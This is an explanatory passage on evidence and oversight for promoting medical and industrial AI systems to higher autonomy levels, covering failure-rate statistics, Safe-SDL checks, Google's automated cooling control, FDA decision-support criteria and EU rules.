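A failure rate of 1% might be acceptable if a failure means a spilled sample. It would be far too high for a norepinephrine controller that adjusts the dose every five minutes, because the controller would fail about once every eight hours. Even at 1 failure in 10,000 adjustments, it would fail about once every 35 days of continuous use.

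The calculation also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble future ones. Suppose that 1% of operations use an unstable chemical, and the system mishandles it one time in five. About three of the 300 runs would involve that chemical, and there is a 51% chance that all three would go well. A laboratory would learn more from 30 runs with the unstable chemical than from another 300 with water.

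Another problem is that restarting the count after each incident lets a system with a constant failure rate of 1% eventually complete 300 clean runs in a row by luck, after an average of about 1,900 runs and 19 incidents. Restarting is fair if the correction removed the cause of the incident. Otherwise, the laboratory should keep the earlier runs in the calculation. With one failure on record, it would need about 470 runs in total to support the same 1% bound.

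#### Runs with a person watching

A person watches all the clean runs at Level 2, and Level 3 removes most of that protection. Suppose 1% of the system's commands would cause an accident, and the person stops 95% of those. One operation in 2,000 then ends in an accident, so the system has an 86% chance of completing 300 clean runs. After promotion, if nobody is watching closely enough to stop the bad commands, the system will cause an accident in about 1 in 100 operations.

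The laboratory can avoid this mistake by counting each dangerous command that a person stopped as a failure of the system. It would then expect about three failures in 300 runs, assuming the operator recorded them. Some of the stopped commands would have been harmless, so someone has to review them, perhaps by running them in a simulation.

Automatic checks don't cause this problem if they stay in place after the promotion. In the *Safe-SDL* design, software simulates each planned operation and tests it against safety limits before the equipment moves. In one example, the AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicts a dangerous rise in temperature. The safety software rejects the command, and the planner revises it to add the catalyst gradually over 30 minutes. A clean run that depended on this check is fair evidence about Level 3, because the check will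 still run at that level.

*Safe-SDL* supports its design with examples of this kind and with benchmarks on which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. These are good reasons to have the checks, but they don't establish that a few hundred runs are enough.

### How the frameworks limit the damage

Supporters of staged autonomy can reply that nobody has to prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if failures are rare, minor and quickly caught. Their frameworks try to meet these conditions in several ways.

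Most proposed frameworks confine the system to a narrow task. Shujaat calls the permitted area the clinical operating domain, which covers the setting, type of patient, procedure and equipment, and how long an action remains reversible. A hospital might allow the norepinephrine controller to act alone only after abdominal surgery, with a clear arterial signal and a dose between 2 and 8 micrograms a minute. The test runs would then be more like the later ones, although 300 of them would still give an upper bound of 1%. Each extension would need its own evidence, so covering ten groups of patients to the same standard would take 3,000 runs.

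This restriction would change little in medicine at present. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that most of these systems already work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by clinicians.

Another safeguard is to start with actions that people can undo. Shujaat contrasts planning the stages of an orthodontic aligner with cutting bone, which carries a very different risk even at the same level of autonomy. At Level 3 of the dental scheme, the system has to stop for a check before any irreversible step. But reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so a nurse can correct an overdose quickly, but she can't undo a stroke caused by the high blood pressure.

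Automatic demotion limits how often a failure can recur. If someone notices the first failure at once and demotion always follows, each promotion leads to at most one failure, whatever the failure rate. If the failure goes unnoticed for another 200 operations, a system with a 1% failure rate will fail about two more times. The safeguard therefore depends on the monitoring, and it can't prevent the first failure, which may be fatal.

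Demoting a system also requires a person who can take over its work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between two forms of oversight, spotting errors in a system's output and taking over when it fails, and a person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely. A nurse who has approved doses well for six months has shown that she can spot errors, but not that she can take over the pump.

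### A move from advice to control at Google

In 2016 Google began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of its data centres. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 Google had let the software change the settings directly.

Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination that met its safety limits. It discarded actions when its predictions of their effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checked the settings again before applying them. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules. Google kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

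Google, which built the system, reported that cooling was 12% more energy-efficient when automatic control began than it had been before, and about 30% more efficient after nine months. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the weather or the equipment could explain part of the gain. The figures also don't measure how often the safeguards intervened.

The conditions were unusually favourable because temperatures in a large cooling plant change slowly, most settings are easy to reverse, and a proven control system was ready to take over. The case is good evidence that an organisation can move from recommendations to automatic control under these conditions. Intensive care staff have much less time to notice a mistake, and no set of ordinary rules could look after a patient without a nurse.

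### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some decision support software. US law excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
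2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as single test results, patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely mainly on the software.

Software for patients or their families fails the third criterion because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how the FDA currently interprets the law.

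Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. The table shows the effect of this rule by comparing pairs of similar products. Software in the first column gives only one recommendation, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

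| Device requirements not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for long-term lower back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

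These distinctions do not match the four stages, so an alert can face stricter regulation than a recommendation. Software that only sounds an alarm for sepsis is regulated as a device, while software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment may be exempt. Stricter regulation of alerts is reasonable if the main danger is that nobody has time to check the output.

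For the patient with falling blood pressure, all four versions of the system would be devices, because they all analyse a continuous signal from her artery. The version that only issues alerts would already be a device, so connecting the software to the pump wouldn't change whether it counts as one. The guidance covers which software counts as a device but doesn't set out what evidence a manufacturer would need for each version.

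It also leaves some doubt about what counts as urgent. The law firm Covington's commentary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA moved its restriction on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining the term. The FDA's examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include software that uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure. Such a prediction may give doctors much more time than a sepsis alarm does.

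Developers could test whether doctors have time to review the basis for a recommendation by measuring how long the review takes and comparing that with the intervention window. A review that takes four minutes is realistic if the decision can wait an hour, but not if the patient needs treatment within five minutes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning defines three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The guidance applies only to Levels 1 and 2.

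The EU AI Act doesn't set out stages of autonomy for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act allows fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, but requires a design that people can oversee. Where relevant, the design must include built-in limits that the system can't override.

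### Does a single ladder make sense?

Many systems have functions that differ too much to fit a ladder of autonomy, in which each level involves more authority than the one below and a system can move up one level at a time.

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to combine automation with human oversight in critical infrastructure, and expect one organisation to switch between them or use several at once. A power company might let software balance the load on its grid within milliseconds without human involvement. A supervisor might monitor software that schedules maintenance. When restoring power after a failure, a person would have to approve each important step. In a major crisis, people would set the goals and limits, and the software would work within them.

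The load balancer has the most autonomy because people are too slow to do its job. It can't start by making recommendations, since the grid might fail before an operator had read the first one. The company has to test it in simulations, and by running it alongside the existing controls without letting it act, before giving it full control of a small part of the grid. Requiring six months of approved recommendations first would prevent the company from using the software where it is most useful.

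The order of the levels can also vary. The dental robot at Level 3 carries out a plan that the dentist chose. Software that decides which patients a clinic sees first, but leaves the calls to a receptionist, makes decisions without carrying them out. Neither clearly has more authority than the other, and evidence that a robot follows a path accurately does not show whether it could choose a good one.

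Shujaat proposes rating each function separately, which avoids these problems. The norepinephrine controller already works this way, since it acts alone only within a set range of doses. A hospital could let it recommend a second drug without ever letting it give that drug.

The disadvantage of rating each function separately is complexity. A product with five functions and three levels for each has 243 combinations, and the nurse needs to know which one is running. A single ladder is cruder but easier for staff to remember. A hospital could get most of the benefit of separate ratings by allowing only a few combinations, testing the switches between them, and showing the current one on the pump's screen.
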